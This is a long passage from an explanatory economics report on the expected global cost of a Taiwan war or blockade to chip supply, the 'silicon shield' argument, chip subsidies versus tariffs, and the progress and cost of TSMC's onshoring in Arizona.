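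Stockpiles would help too, although Bloomberg Economics expects normal inventories to run out within weeks. A three-month reserve would cover a quarter of a year-long interruption and a larger share of a shorter one. A shorter interruption may be more realistic. Bloomberg Economics assumes a year to keep its scenarios comparable, but it thinks a war might last a few months and a blockade would end well before a year was up. Even after shipping resumed, fabs that had only stood idle could take months to start exporting again, and bombed ones much longer.

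How long the damage would last is even less certain. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a much gloomier forecast that world processor output would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The first-year loss could be most of the total if the 20-month estimate is right, but only a small part of it if output stays low for 15 years.

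Several omissions make the total too low. Bloomberg's figure for the United States excludes the loss of Chinese minerals and magnets, which China would probably stop exporting immediately. It may also understate how far AI shares and investment would fall. If all chip-dependent production stopped, rather than shrinking in proportion to the chip supply, the world would lose more than 15 per cent of its output. GDP also excludes deaths, which most people would consider the worst part of a war.

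Lost AI progress is harder to value. Existing data centres would keep running, but developers could not expand them as planned, and progress would almost certainly slow, according to the forum post. If new AI would otherwise raise world output by 1 per cent a year, a 20-month delay would leave output about 1.7 per cent lower than it would have been, or roughly $1.8 trillion a year at today's level of output, until the world caught up. The 1 per cent figure is illustrative. Someone who shares Barnett's fears about AI might count the delay as a benefit.

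### What protection is worth

As with the heat-pump chips, the expected yearly loss is the loss multiplied by its chance of happening each year. If the chance of war is 1 per cent a year, the expected loss is $106 billion a year (0.01 × $10.6 trillion). Removing the danger entirely would be worth that much, but building more factories can't do that. Spare chipmaking capacity that prevented a tenth of the loss would be worth $10.6 billion a year.

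| Chance of war each year | Chance within ten years | Expected loss per year | Value per year of preventing a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | $10.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 0.5% | 5% | $53 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 1% | 10% | $106 billion | $10.6 billion |
| 3% | 26% | $318 billion | $31.8 billion |
| 5% | 40% | $530 billion | $53 billion |

The value of the same factories varies fiftyfold between the top row and the bottom. Bloomberg Economics calls the probability of an invasion low for now but rising, and gives no number. The second column helps check any numerical estimate, since a probability of 5 per cent a year implies that war within a decade is almost as likely as not.

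Dividing a policy's yearly cost by the loss it would prevent in a war gives the yearly chance of war at which the policy breaks even. If spare capacity costs an extra $20 billion a year and would prevent a tenth of the loss, it breaks even at about 1.9 per cent. The $20 billion should cover only the extra cost of producing outside Taiwan, not the full price of the fabs, because the fabs also earn revenue in peacetime.

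Preventing a tenth of the loss would be hard, because spare fabs cannot reopen ports or restore trade with China. If the loss from chips alone is at most the $5.9 trillion of the blockade scenario, replacing a tenth of the missing chips would save up to $590 billion. At a 1 per cent annual chance of war, that is worth up to $5.9 billion a year. The first replacement chips might save more than the average, because they could go to the most urgent users. That is one reason to want modest extra capacity rather than self-sufficiency. The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations* takes this view, and proposes judging American chip subsidies mainly by how far they reduce the short-term cost of a sudden disruption.

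These values also cover the whole world. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so the United States would lose about $2 trillion in Bloomberg's war scenario. At a 1 per cent chance of war, preventing a tenth of that loss is worth $2 billion a year to Americans, less than a fifth of the world's benefit. An American government that counted only the benefit to its own citizens would build too little, unless it planned to keep the chips at home in a crisis. But a cautious government could reasonably pay more than the expected loss, as households do for fire insurance.

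These calculations assume that building spare capacity does not change the chance of war. Suppose it cuts the loss from a war by a tenth, to $9.54 trillion, but raises the yearly chance of war from 1 per cent to 1.11 per cent. The expected yearly loss is then still $106 billion, so the world gains nothing from the extra factories. Their value therefore depends on whether reliance on Taiwan's chips helps to prevent a war.

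### The silicon shield

People often call Taiwan's chip industry its "silicon shield". China would suffer badly if the fabs stopped, so it has a reason not to attack. The United States would suffer too, which gives it a reason to defend Taiwan and gives China a reason to expect that it will. Bloomberg's earlier estimate of about $10 trillion, which The Columbian published in 2024, came with a version of this argument: the cost would be so high for everyone that Taiwan's ambiguous status might last, even though nobody likes it much.

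Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that the fabs protect Taiwan only because they depend on so many other countries. An invader can pump oil from a captured field, as Japan planned to do in Indonesia in the Second World War. If TSMC could make chips using only Taiwanese inputs, China would have a similar reason to seize it. But the fabs need Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, and an invader would lose access to all of them. In their view, deterrence depends on whether a country can replace what it buys, not on how much it trades. They point out that large trade volumes did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and that Russia then found other buyers for its energy.

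This is a convincing argument that China could not simply take over the world's best chip factories. But it mostly just removes a reason to invade. To be deterred, China must expect to lose something by invading that it would otherwise keep. Pham and Scholten discuss the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade promotes peace only when leaders expect it to continue. After the American export controls, China can expect further restrictions whether or not it attacks. But it still imports many ordinary chips and the parts for its electronics factories, so it has a lot left to lose.

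Others think that chips hardly affect whether China would go to war over Taiwan. Sherry Hsiao argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that China's leaders wanted unification long before AI chips mattered, and would want it even if Taiwan made none. As evidence, Hsiao notes that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using overseas foundries, including TSMC. China would have little reason to do this if it planned to capture TSMC.

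The proposed ban suggests that China is not after the fabs, but it is poor evidence that the shield never worked, because it would also reduce what China has to lose in a war. Hsiao's argument about motives is stronger. In Bloomberg's account, the most likely trigger for an invasion is a belief in Beijing that Taiwan is about to separate permanently. Chinese leaders might then attack despite the losses. According to Bloomberg Economics, the risk of failure is the main thing holding them back for now, because failure would be a catastrophe for the Communist Party. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, also doubts that the United States could deter China if Beijing came to see force as its only route to unification.

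The chips might also make war more likely. Vision of Humanity suggests that their importance could increase China's incentive to take control of them, because whoever did would have enormous influence over the world economy. The fabs depend on foreign inputs, which weakens this argument, but China might gain from denying the chips to the United States even if it could never run the fabs itself. If AI determines which country is stronger, as many people in both governments seem to believe, stopping production could hurt the American lead more than anything China could do at home. The forum post on war timelines presents this as less certain, because China also depends on Taiwan and the United States might keep much of its lead in compute.

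Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that American reliance on TSMC could also pull the United States into a war with a nuclear power over interests that matter little to most Americans. Defense Priorities argues that a war between the United States and China would do far more harm than the chip shortage it was meant to prevent. Bloomberg's figures are consistent with this, since the war costs the United States about twice as much as the blockade, before counting any deaths. But the figures can't settle whether to defend Taiwan, because a promise to fight may prevent the attack.

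### Trade and war since 1950

Evidence from other countries can help a little. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) tests whether trade prevents war, using military conflicts between 1950 and 2000. In its theory, a country is less likely to fight if war would destroy more of its gains from trade. Suppose trade with a neighbour is worth 10 a year to a country. If it has no other trading partners, it would lose all 10 in a war with that neighbour. If it could replace 8 by trading with others, it would lose only 2. Trade between two countries should therefore make them less likely to fight each other, while their trade with other countries should make them more likely to.

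Countries that expect to fight may already trade less, so simply comparing trade with conflict would be misleading. The study addressed this partly with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the differences in trade caused by something that has no direct effect on whether two countries fight.

The results supported both predictions. Trade between two countries reduced the chance of conflict between them, and greater openness to the rest of the world increased it. The effects were surprisingly large for countries close together and much smaller for distant ones, the three economists write in a summary on VoxEU, an economics website.

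China and Taiwan are close together and trade heavily, so these findings support the silicon shield argument. They also suggest that the shield could weaken if China builds its own fabs or finds other suppliers, because it would then be like the country that can replace 8 of the 10. But the data end in 2000, before leading-edge chipmaking became so concentrated in Taiwan. An average over many pairs of countries may also be a poor guide to this dispute, in which China denies that Taiwan is a country.

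A war between the United States and China would draw in allies on at least one side. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig think global trade makes a war between two large coalitions less likely, because each side would lose many trading partners at once, but they acknowledge that nobody can test this.

### Taiwan keeps its newest technology at home

Taiwan's government acts as though dependence on the island's chips deters war. In July 2026 TSMC announced plans to invest another $100 billion in the United States. The cabinet responded that it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

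The American government wants to move faster, and aims to meet 40 per cent of the country's demand for advanced chips from domestic production by the end of President Trump's term, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Taiwan has called moving 40 per cent of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible". But the American target is a share of US demand, not of Taiwan's capacity, so the United States could reach it even if Taiwan refused to move that much.

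Whether Taiwan should worry about TSMC's American plants depends on how they would affect an American president's choice in a crisis. If the United States had enough chips of its own, it would have less reason to defend Taiwan. But it could also fight for longer without wrecking its economy, which could make a promise to defend Taiwan more believable. RAND's researchers expect resilience to strengthen deterrence, and they recommend moving some of TSMC's production abroad. Goldstein fears that the plants will tie the United States more closely to Taiwan. That seems most likely if the plants cannot run for long without Taiwanese engineers and parts, but then they would also do little to protect the American chip supply in a war.

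It may be a reasonable compromise for Taiwan to keep only its newest chipmaking technology at home. In peacetime, developers competing to build the best AI models would still want the latest chips from Taiwan, and so would still care what happened to the island. In a war, an American fab one or two generations behind would be far more useful than none. Cars, hospital equipment and most weapons do not need the latest chips, and AI developers could use a larger number of older ones, though this would use more electricity. The United States could then protect itself against much of the harm from losing Taiwan's chips and still have a strong reason to prevent that loss.

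## How large a subsidy is justified, and is it better than a tariff?

A government that wants more chip factories at home can pay companies to build them, or it can tax imported chips until building at home becomes profitable. Economists usually prefer subsidies because of the targeting principle, which holds that a policy should act as directly as possible on what the government wants to change, in this case the number of factories at home.

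### Paying for the factories

Suppose a country imports 100 million chips a year at $100 each, and its government wants to replace 20 million of them with domestic chips. Domestic factories could make at most that many, at a cost of $120 each.

| | Subsidy of $20 per home-made chip | Tariff of $20 per imported chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made at home | 20 million | 20 million |
| Price that buyers pay | $100 | $120 |
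| Chips bought | 100 million | 90 million |
| Extra cost of making chips at home | $400 million | $400 million |
| Loss from chips that people no longer buy | None | $100 million |
| Effect on the government's budget | –$400 million | +$1.4 billion |

The subsidy and the tariff produce the same factories, but the tariff makes every chip more expensive. People therefore stop buying 10 million chips that were worth about $110 each to them and that the country could have imported for $100 each. The tariff also raises costs for carmakers and data-centre builders, whose foreign competitors still pay $100, and it doesn't help the home factories sell abroad.

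Kooi applies the targeting principle to national security. In Kooi's theory, cheap imports can weaken a country by driving out its own factories, so worrying about dependence is reasonable. But imports do this damage by discouraging investment, which a government can support directly. Kooi proves that a small open economy, one too small to affect world prices, should set its tariffs at zero and subsidise investment in the capacity it would need in a conflict.

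By this reasoning, the European Union should subsidise its own solar-panel makers instead of taxing Chinese panels. Germany should have considered taxing investment in factories that relied on cheap Russian gas, rather than the gas itself. Kooi also disagrees with Adam Smith's support for the Navigation Act. Smith was right that Britain needed ships and sailors, but Britain could have paid for them and still let merchants hire cheaper Dutch ships.

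The zero-tariff result needs several assumptions, and the United States does not meet all of them.

- The country cannot affect world prices. Miao estimates that the United States accounts for about a quarter of world demand for advanced chips, so an American tariff might force foreign sellers to lower their prices. That is an old argument for tariffs and has nothing to do with security. The gain would come mostly at the expense of Taiwan and South Korea, and it would be small while TSMC has more orders than it can fill.
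- The government cares only about its own resilience. If it also wants its adversary to have more to lose, Kooi's model favours lower tariffs on the adversary's goods in peacetime and higher ones in a conflict.
- The government can subsidise investment and pay for it with a tax that doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Real taxes discourage work or investment, so the money for a subsidy costs more than it appears to.

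### The American chip tariff and the Taiwan deal

The United States uses both subsidies and tariffs. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 committed $52.7 billion to American chip manufacturing and research. A 25 per cent tariff on some advanced chips took effect on 15 January 2026, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The White House imposed it under Section 232, which it also used for tariffs on kitchen cabinets.

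The US semiconductor tariff covers only logic chips within certain bands of performance and memory speed, which in practice means AI accelerators, as Stan (2026) explains in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. Most buyers of these chips are exempt, because the tariff has seven exemptions for uses that include research, start-ups, consumer electronics and, most importantly, American data centres.

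President Trump's proclamation, published in the Federal Register (2026), describes a possible second phase in which, as the commerce secretary recommended, trade negotiations would be followed by "significant" tariffs on a wider range of chips, with lower rates for companies that invest in American chip production. The Commerce Department's review of data-centre chips was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August. By then, officials were preparing tariffs that could also cover servers, laptops and games consoles, according to Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*. On 2 September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the policy would be "targeted", exempting companies that produced in the United States, and that others should expect tariffs (The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026)).

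Taiwan negotiated its terms early, in a deal announced in January 2026. Taiwanese companies are to make $250 billion of new direct investment in the United States, and Taiwan is to provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees, which protect lenders if a borrower fails to repay. In return, Taiwanese companies get better treatment under Section 232 if they verifiably expand their American capacity, as Mondaq's *Trump administration adopts a dual track approach* reports. Taiwan's general tariff rate is separate, and has been 10 per cent since 24 July under a different law, because the earlier tariffs lost their legal basis (TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026)).

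The investment pledges have kept growing. In July TSMC added $100 billion, bringing its American plans to $265 billion, an increase that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credited to the deal. On 4 December TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion, for a potential total of $365 billion, Brie Stimson (2026) reports in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) notes that the latest formal statements still give $265 billion.

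### Revenue, leverage and guaranteed demand

In the chip example, the tariff raises $1.4 billion while the subsidy costs $400 million, but this comparison makes the tariff look better than it is, because buyers of chips and of everything made with them pay most of the $1.4 billion. Higher prices reduce what wages can buy, so a tariff discourages work much as an income tax does, and it also distorts which chips buyers choose. A government that only needs revenue would do better with a broad tax.

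The American tariff has raised too little money to be much of a test. In *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, Jingyue Hsiao (2026) reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with little or no tariff paid. A 25 per cent tariff on all of them would have raised about $36 billion, or two-thirds of the CHIPS Act's budget, if purchases had not fallen, but they would have. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that ending the data-centre exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. Its members have an interest in a high estimate. Still, a tariff that drives data centres abroad would work against the aim of securing the country's supply of compute.

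The argument that tariffs give leverage is stronger. Taiwan agreed to the investment deal under threat of wider tariffs, and TSMC then expanded its plans. It is less clear how much of the expansion the threat caused. TSMC had already planned to invest $165 billion in the United States before the July increase. It also had full order books and large American customers, so it might have built more anyway.

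Tariff relief in return for building a factory is in effect an investment subsidy. If $10 billion of a company's chips enter the United States each year, an exemption from a 25 per cent tariff is worth up to $2.5 billion a year to the company and its customers. This comes closer to the targeting principle than an ordinary tariff, because the company has to build something to get the exemption. But the size of the subsidy depends on how much the company exports to the United States rather than on how useful its factory would be in a war, so a small firm that makes an irreplaceable chemical would get almost nothing.

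Supporters also argue that a tariff gives American buyers a reason to order from domestic fabs, whose fixed costs are so high that running half-empty would be ruinous. However, a tariff on chips alone can reduce those orders by encouraging manufacturers to assemble their products abroad. A manufacturer that imports $200 of chips to assemble a laptop in Texas would pay $50 in tariffs, while one that assembles the laptop in Vietnam and ships it to Texas would pay nothing. This is presumably why officials want to tax laptops and servers too, which spreads the cost to many more buyers. If the worry is a lack of orders, the government could promise to buy a certain number of chips itself.

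The demand argument is strongest where a dominant foreign producer can cut its prices until a newcomer fails. A one-off building grant does not protect a company against that. In August 2026 the White House set price floors and a 15 per cent tariff on products made from polysilicon, a raw material for chips and solar panels that comes mainly from China (BNN Bloomberg, *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips*, 2026). The tariff was due to take effect on 4 December. It could raise costs for American fabs, whose silicon wafers are made from polysilicon, but chip companies that invest in the United States can get exemptions (Chuang, *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*, 2026). A government could avoid raising fabs' costs by guaranteeing domestic producers a minimum price and paying the difference itself whenever the market price fell below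 it.

The supposed benefits of a tariff also conflict with one another. If it brings production home, it stops raising revenue, and if the government bargains it away, it no longer guarantees demand. A fab owner needs the protection to last for decades, but a president can end it by proclamation. Ruhl has the same worry about resilience policy in general, because changes of government make long-term commitments hard to keep once the short-term costs add up. A construction grant is less exposed to this risk, since a later president cannot easily take back a finished fab.

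### Kooi's estimates

To estimate which industries deserve a subsidy, Kooi simulates the effect of a conflict on American industry, using 2017 data for 241 sectors. He runs one version in which only trade between the United States and Taiwan stops, and another in which the United States also loses its trade with China. The model calculates how much more valuable each sector's factories and equipment would become.

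Kooi's subsidy rule multiplies that increase by the adversary's bargaining strength, θ. Since nobody knows θ, Kooi sets it to its maximum of 1, which gives an upper limit on the subsidy.

| Trade that stops | Sector and rank | Ceiling, as a share of peacetime earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan only | Semiconductors (1st) | 7.6% |
| Taiwan only | Vehicle electronics (2nd) | 2.8% |
| China and Taiwan | Broadcast and wireless equipment (1st) | 107% |
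| China and Taiwan | Light fittings (2nd) | 77% |
| China and Taiwan | Semiconductors (16th) | 9.7% |

Semiconductors rank first if only Taiwan is cut off, but a ceiling of 7 or 8 per cent is a weak case for large subsidies. Kooi suspects that the trade data miss much of the dependence. The official category includes more than chips, and many Taiwanese chips go to another country first, so they don't count as imports from Taiwan. Correcting for both roughly doubles the share of imports at risk, which raises the ceiling to about 30 per cent and moves semiconductors up to fifth in the wider conflict.

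The CHIPS Act gave companies a tax credit worth 25 per cent of their investment, and in 2025 Congress raised it to 35 per cent for plants that enter service from 2026. These rates are not directly comparable with Kooi's percentages, which apply to earnings. With a 25 per cent credit, an investor pays $75 for a $100 fab and can accept earnings a quarter lower than usual. It would take a subsidy of a third to raise those earnings back to the usual level. On Kooi's measure, the original CHIPS Act rate is therefore about 33 per cent, slightly above even the corrected ceiling, and the present rate is about 54 per cent. If θ were 0.1, the corrected subsidy would be only 3 per cent.

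But the model probably understates how badly a war would hurt chip buyers. In the model, other countries can sell the United States as many chips as it wants without raising their prices, and in the Taiwan version those countries can still buy from Taiwan. In a real war, everyone would lose Taiwanese chips at once, and Korean fabs would have little spare capacity. The 30 per cent ceiling therefore applies only to the milder event in the model.

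Light fittings rank second, which is another reason for caution. The United States bought many of them from China in 2017, so makers outside China would do well if that trade stopped. But a country can keep using its old lamps for a year much more easily than a hospital can do without replacement chips. The model makes inputs harder to replace than consumer goods, but within each category it does not distinguish shortages that would be a nuisance from those that would be an emergency.

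### Miao's estimates

In Miao's model, foundries decide where to build before they know whether trade will continue or break down. If it breaks down, a fab can serve only its local market. Foundries anticipate this risk and spread out their fabs somewhat, but they do so to protect their profits rather than local buyers.

| Chance that trade breaks down | Suppliers | Best American subsidy | Gain in American welfare |
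|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Two | 9.4% | 1.0% |
| 20% | One | 19.7% | 4.3% |
| 35% | Full model, with technical progress | 25% | 6% |

The gains are in what consumers get from advanced chips, not in national income. Technology is fixed in the first two rows, but in the last, companies can respond to the subsidy by innovating faster. Innovation accounts for only 15 per cent of the gain in that row, so most of the benefit comes from more capacity.

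The best subsidy rate doubles when there is one supplier instead of two, although the risk is the same. A monopolist keeps output low to hold prices up, and part of the subsidy corrects this by encouraging it to build more. That part would be worth paying even if war were impossible, so a rate such as 19.7 per cent is not justified by security alone.

Miao's 35 per cent risk happens to justify exactly the 25 per cent rate that Congress first chose, but 35 per cent is a very high chance of a breakdown in a single period of the model. If a period is one year, it is seven times the highest risk of war considered earlier, 5 per cent. The figure looks more reasonable if a period is several years and the risk includes export bans and blockades as well as war. But then the breakdown would probably last for only part of the period, so the model's estimate of the harm would be too high.

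### Why the benefits leak abroad

The best subsidy in Miao's analysis is low when the risk is low, because foreigners get most of the benefit in peacetime. A new American fab adds to the world's supply of chips, which lowers the price for every buyer. American taxpayers pay the whole subsidy, but American buyers are only a quarter of the market.

Suppose a subsidy costs the United States $4 billion. In peacetime it saves chip buyers worldwide $8 billion, of which Americans get $2 billion. If trade breaks down, American buyers keep all the chips, which are scarce and worth $12 billion to them. The expected benefit to Americans covers the cost only if the chance of a breakdown is at least 20 per cent (0.8 × $2 billion + 0.2 × $12 billion = $4 billion). For the world, the subsidy is worthwhile even if trade never breaks down, because the $8 billion saving exceeds the cost.

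Other countries may therefore gain from American subsidies. In Miao's model, a 25 per cent American subsidy raises consumer welfare elsewhere by 4.6 per cent when the risk of a breakdown is 20 per cent, and 70 per cent of that gain comes from faster innovation. Other countries would lose during a breakdown, because some fabs would have moved to the United States, but their peacetime gains outweigh that loss.

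Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, find that the knowledge foundries gain from experience also spreads across borders. Chip designers and equipment suppliers work with foundries in several countries and carry know-how between them. This weakens the case for subsidising a national champion to get ahead, since its rivals learn from the experience that taxpayers paid for. But Goldberg and colleagues stress that companies choose to share this knowledge and can exclude a country from it. A government therefore cannot rely on getting this knowledge from abroad, especially in a conflict.

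The CHIPS Act tries to limit one kind of leak by barring the companies it subsidizes from expanding chipmaking in "countries of concern", mainly China. Miao finds that this could backfire. If leading foreign companies have no fabs in China when trade breaks down, weaker Chinese firms get the whole home market, and the profits help them catch up. Whether they catch up depends partly on how well the restrictions keep foreign technology from them.

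Goldberg and colleagues leave the effects of a subsidy race between countries to future work. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) models such a race for products that become more useful as more people buy them. AI chips are an example, because programmers write more software for widely used chips. Each buyer ignores this benefit to the others, so people buy too few of these products. In the model, two governments subsidise their own companies' research, and each subsidy encourages the other government to offer more. Both countries can end up better off than with no subsidies if the network effect is strong and the products don't compete closely, as with one country's processors and another's memory. If the effect is weak or the products are close substitutes, the companies mostly take customers from each other, and the race does more harm than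 good.

Foundries competing to make the same processors seem closer to the harmful case. But the model doesn't include war, so it leaves out the main reason for duplicating foundries. It also gives an unexpected argument against tariffs, because a country can gain by subsidising imports when the network effect is strong enough and the foreign product is not a close rival.

### Is security an excuse?

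All these calculations assume that the government wants to find and apply the right subsidy. Critics since Smith have suspected that governments would rather help industries with good lobbyists, and the recent spread of security tariffs gives them some support. In August 2026 President Trump announced tariffs on drones and drone parts, citing a threat to national security (ABC News' *Trump signs proclamations imposing new drone tariffs* (2026)). In October, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026) announced tariffs on robots and industrial machinery. The case for a security tariff is obvious for drones, which are weapons, and respectable for machine tools, but harder to make for kitchen cabinets. Tariffs on machinery may also raise the cost of the American factories that other policies are meant to encourage.

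Tariff exemptions that depend on what a company has promised to build also give its executives good reason to lobby politicians, and let officials reward the companies they like. Large firms can negotiate their own deals more easily than small ones.

Subsidies are also open to favouritism, but a fixed budget forces officials to choose. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, Kim, who worked on the CHIPS Act programme, says the team received about 500 potential applications, far more than the money would cover, so it had to decide what national security meant and how to measure it. Officials can impose tariffs without making that decision, because each new tariff appears to bring money in. This seems a good practical reason to prefer subsidies.

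Silicon Continent proposes Kooi's rule as a safeguard against an "anything goes" policy. The rule would keep the list of subsidised sectors fairly short. In Kooi's wider conflict, the average subsidy ceiling is 65 per cent for the top five sectors, 22 per cent for the top 25 and 2.4 per cent for the top 100. But a lobbyist could make light fittings pass the test by choosing the right conflict. A government should therefore publish which conflict it is preparing for, and the probability it assumes, before it hears from any industry.

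Economists who agree that the danger is real still disagree about how far to trust governments to deal with it. Rauh points out that free-trade theory assumes a country can rebuild a broken supply chain, but a new American mine takes 29 years to start producing. Ruhl accepts that resilience will sometimes make the economy less efficient, but cites what Europe paid for depending on Russia. The European Commission estimates that higher energy bills cut incomes by about €1,000 per person in 2021–22. Henderson doubts that governments know enough to choose well. Kooi's estimates give this doubt some support, because correcting the import data for a single industry quadrupled that industry's ceiling.

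Quah points out that governments with industrial policies have already accepted that markets can fail, so security is one more consideration for them to weigh and doesn't automatically override the others. Ruhl says they should ask which goods a country must make itself, which it can buy from allies, and whether a policy creates leverage or vulnerability. Ruhl also wants free trade to continue wherever possible, particularly with allies. The chip tariff fits badly with that advice, because the companies it threatens most are in Taiwan and South Korea.

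## What has onshoring delivered so far, and at what price?

Onshoring means moving production into the home country. The United States has subsidised it for advanced chips since 2022, and companies have announced far more production than they have started. But TSMC's first fab in Arizona works well, and the evidence on what it costs to make chips there has improved.

### Grants, a tax credit and a stake in Intel

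Congress set aside $39 billion of the CHIPS Act's $52.7 billion for manufacturing incentives, mainly grants. Dan Kim, the programme's former chief economist, told ChinaTalk that the chip industry invests about $150 billion a year, so the incentives equalled roughly 5 per cent of five years' investment. When security officials asked whether the money could end American dependence on China and Taiwan, Kim said it could not, and doubted that doing so would be sensible even with $3 trillion. The programme aimed instead for at least two competitive clusters of leading-edge fabs, along with some packaging and production of older types of chip. It set no production targets, partly because adding a lot of capacity at once would have crashed the market.

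Companies competed for the grants, which usually covered 5 to 15 per cent of a project's cost. TSMC won $6.6 billion towards a planned $65 billion investment, payable as it reached agreed milestones. The tax credit is likely to cost far more than the grants, because it has no budget limit and any company that builds a qualifying plant can claim it. If $200 billion of TSMC's planned American investment qualified at the current 35 per cent rate, the credit would be worth $70 billion, more than ten times TSMC's grant. Under the 2022 law, construction had to start by the end of 2026 to qualify, which gave companies a reason to start building early.

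Intel won a grant of nearly $7.9 billion in 2024, but in August 2025 the Trump administration changed the terms and took about 10 per cent of Intel's shares for $8.9 billion. Little of this was new money, since $5.7 billion was grant money that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the armed forces. The deal also released Intel from its construction milestones.

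Taxpayers can now profit if Intel recovers, which an ordinary grant would not have allowed. But the government gave up its main leverage over what Intel builds, and Intel had already delayed its first Ohio fab from 2025 to 2030 or later. One part of the deal serves security directly by letting the government buy another 5 per cent of Intel at a fixed price if the company gives up majority control of its foundry business. The stake also creates a conflict of interest, because the government now part-owns a competitor of TSMC while deciding what tariffs TSMC's customers pay.

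### What TSMC has built in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab has been in high-volume production since the last quarter of 2024, according to a company statement posted on the forum SemiWiki. The second fab is complete, and TSMC is installing its machines. *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026), from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, reports that production there should start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. That plan was a revised one, and TSMC originally promised production in 2026.

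| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 4-nanometre | 2022 | Late 2024 |
| 3-nanometre | Late 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| 2-nanometre | Late 2025 | By about 2030 (planned) |
| A14, the next generation | 2028 (planned) | Planned, no date |

Arizona trails Taiwan by about two years on the 4-nanometre process and will trail by almost five on the 3-nanometre one. Still, Arizona's chips are far from obsolete. The family of processes that includes the 4-nanometre one brought in 33 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 3 per cent for the 2-nanometre process, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, launched in 2024, use a 4-nanometre process.

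American workers seem able to match Taiwanese yields, which early sceptics doubted. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that a TSMC executive had put Arizona's yield about four percentage points above that of similar plants in Taiwan. The figure came from the company and covered early production, but Kim, who has since left the government, also describes the 4-nanometre yields as competitive. Kim adds that the start was rough because American suppliers and skills had declined.

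Onshoring has produced chips, but relatively few so far. Apple's executive chair, Tim Cook, said that the number of Apple chips made in Arizona would pass 100 million by the end of 2026, according to Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*. If a wafer yields 500 phone chips, that is 200,000 wafers. TSMC ships well over ten million wafers a year, counting older processes, so Apple's Arizona order is less than 2 per cent of one year's output. Arizona's share of the most advanced chips should eventually be much larger. In 2025, when TSMC planned to invest $165 billion in America, it expected Arizona to have about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips once it had built all the planned plants.

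### Pledged and spent

TSMC's planned American investment has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. The potential total of $365 billion reported on 4 December appears to count the last $100 billion twice. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, spoke that day of an additional $100 billion, but the company then explained that he meant the sum announced in July, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A White House official nevertheless repeated the higher figure.

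Even the $265 billion is a plan without a deadline. When analysts asked in July how soon TSMC would spend the latest $100 billion, Wei said there was no firm schedule and the pace would depend on the market. The $265 billion is meant to pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants and a research centre. So far, one of the 12 is in volume production.

The remaining $265 billion could take TSMC ten years or more to spend, judging by its worldwide budget. The company plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026. Over the next several years it will build 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会*. If spending were proportional to the number of plants, about 30 per cent of it, or $19 billion a year, would go abroad. At that rate the $265 billion would take 14 years, even if Arizona got all the overseas spending. But 张 cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that TSMC will invest $85 billion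 in 2027, and spending at that level would shorten the 14 years to about ten.

The 13 Taiwanese plants also mean TSMC is adding capacity in America without shrinking in Taiwan, so Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking will fall much more slowly than the size of the American pledges suggests.

TSMC expects the finished campus to employ 18,000 people, one for every $15 million invested. A government that mainly wanted jobs could get them far more cheaply elsewhere, so the justification for subsidising these plants has to be security.

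### How much more does an American chip cost?

Estimates of the extra cost of onshoring range from about 5 per cent to several hundred per cent. The best-known study, *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2020), comes from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which was lobbying for subsidies. Other estimates come from Morris Chang, TSMC's founder; Wendell Huang, its finance chief; Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD; and the research firm TechInsights, which published its estimate in 2025.

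| Source | What it compares | Extra cost in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, 2023 | Constructing a fab's building and facilities | 300–400% |
| Chang, 2022 | Making a chip | 50% |
| BCG, 2020 | Building and running a fab for ten years | About 30% |
| Su, 2025 | The price AMD pays for chips | 5–20% |
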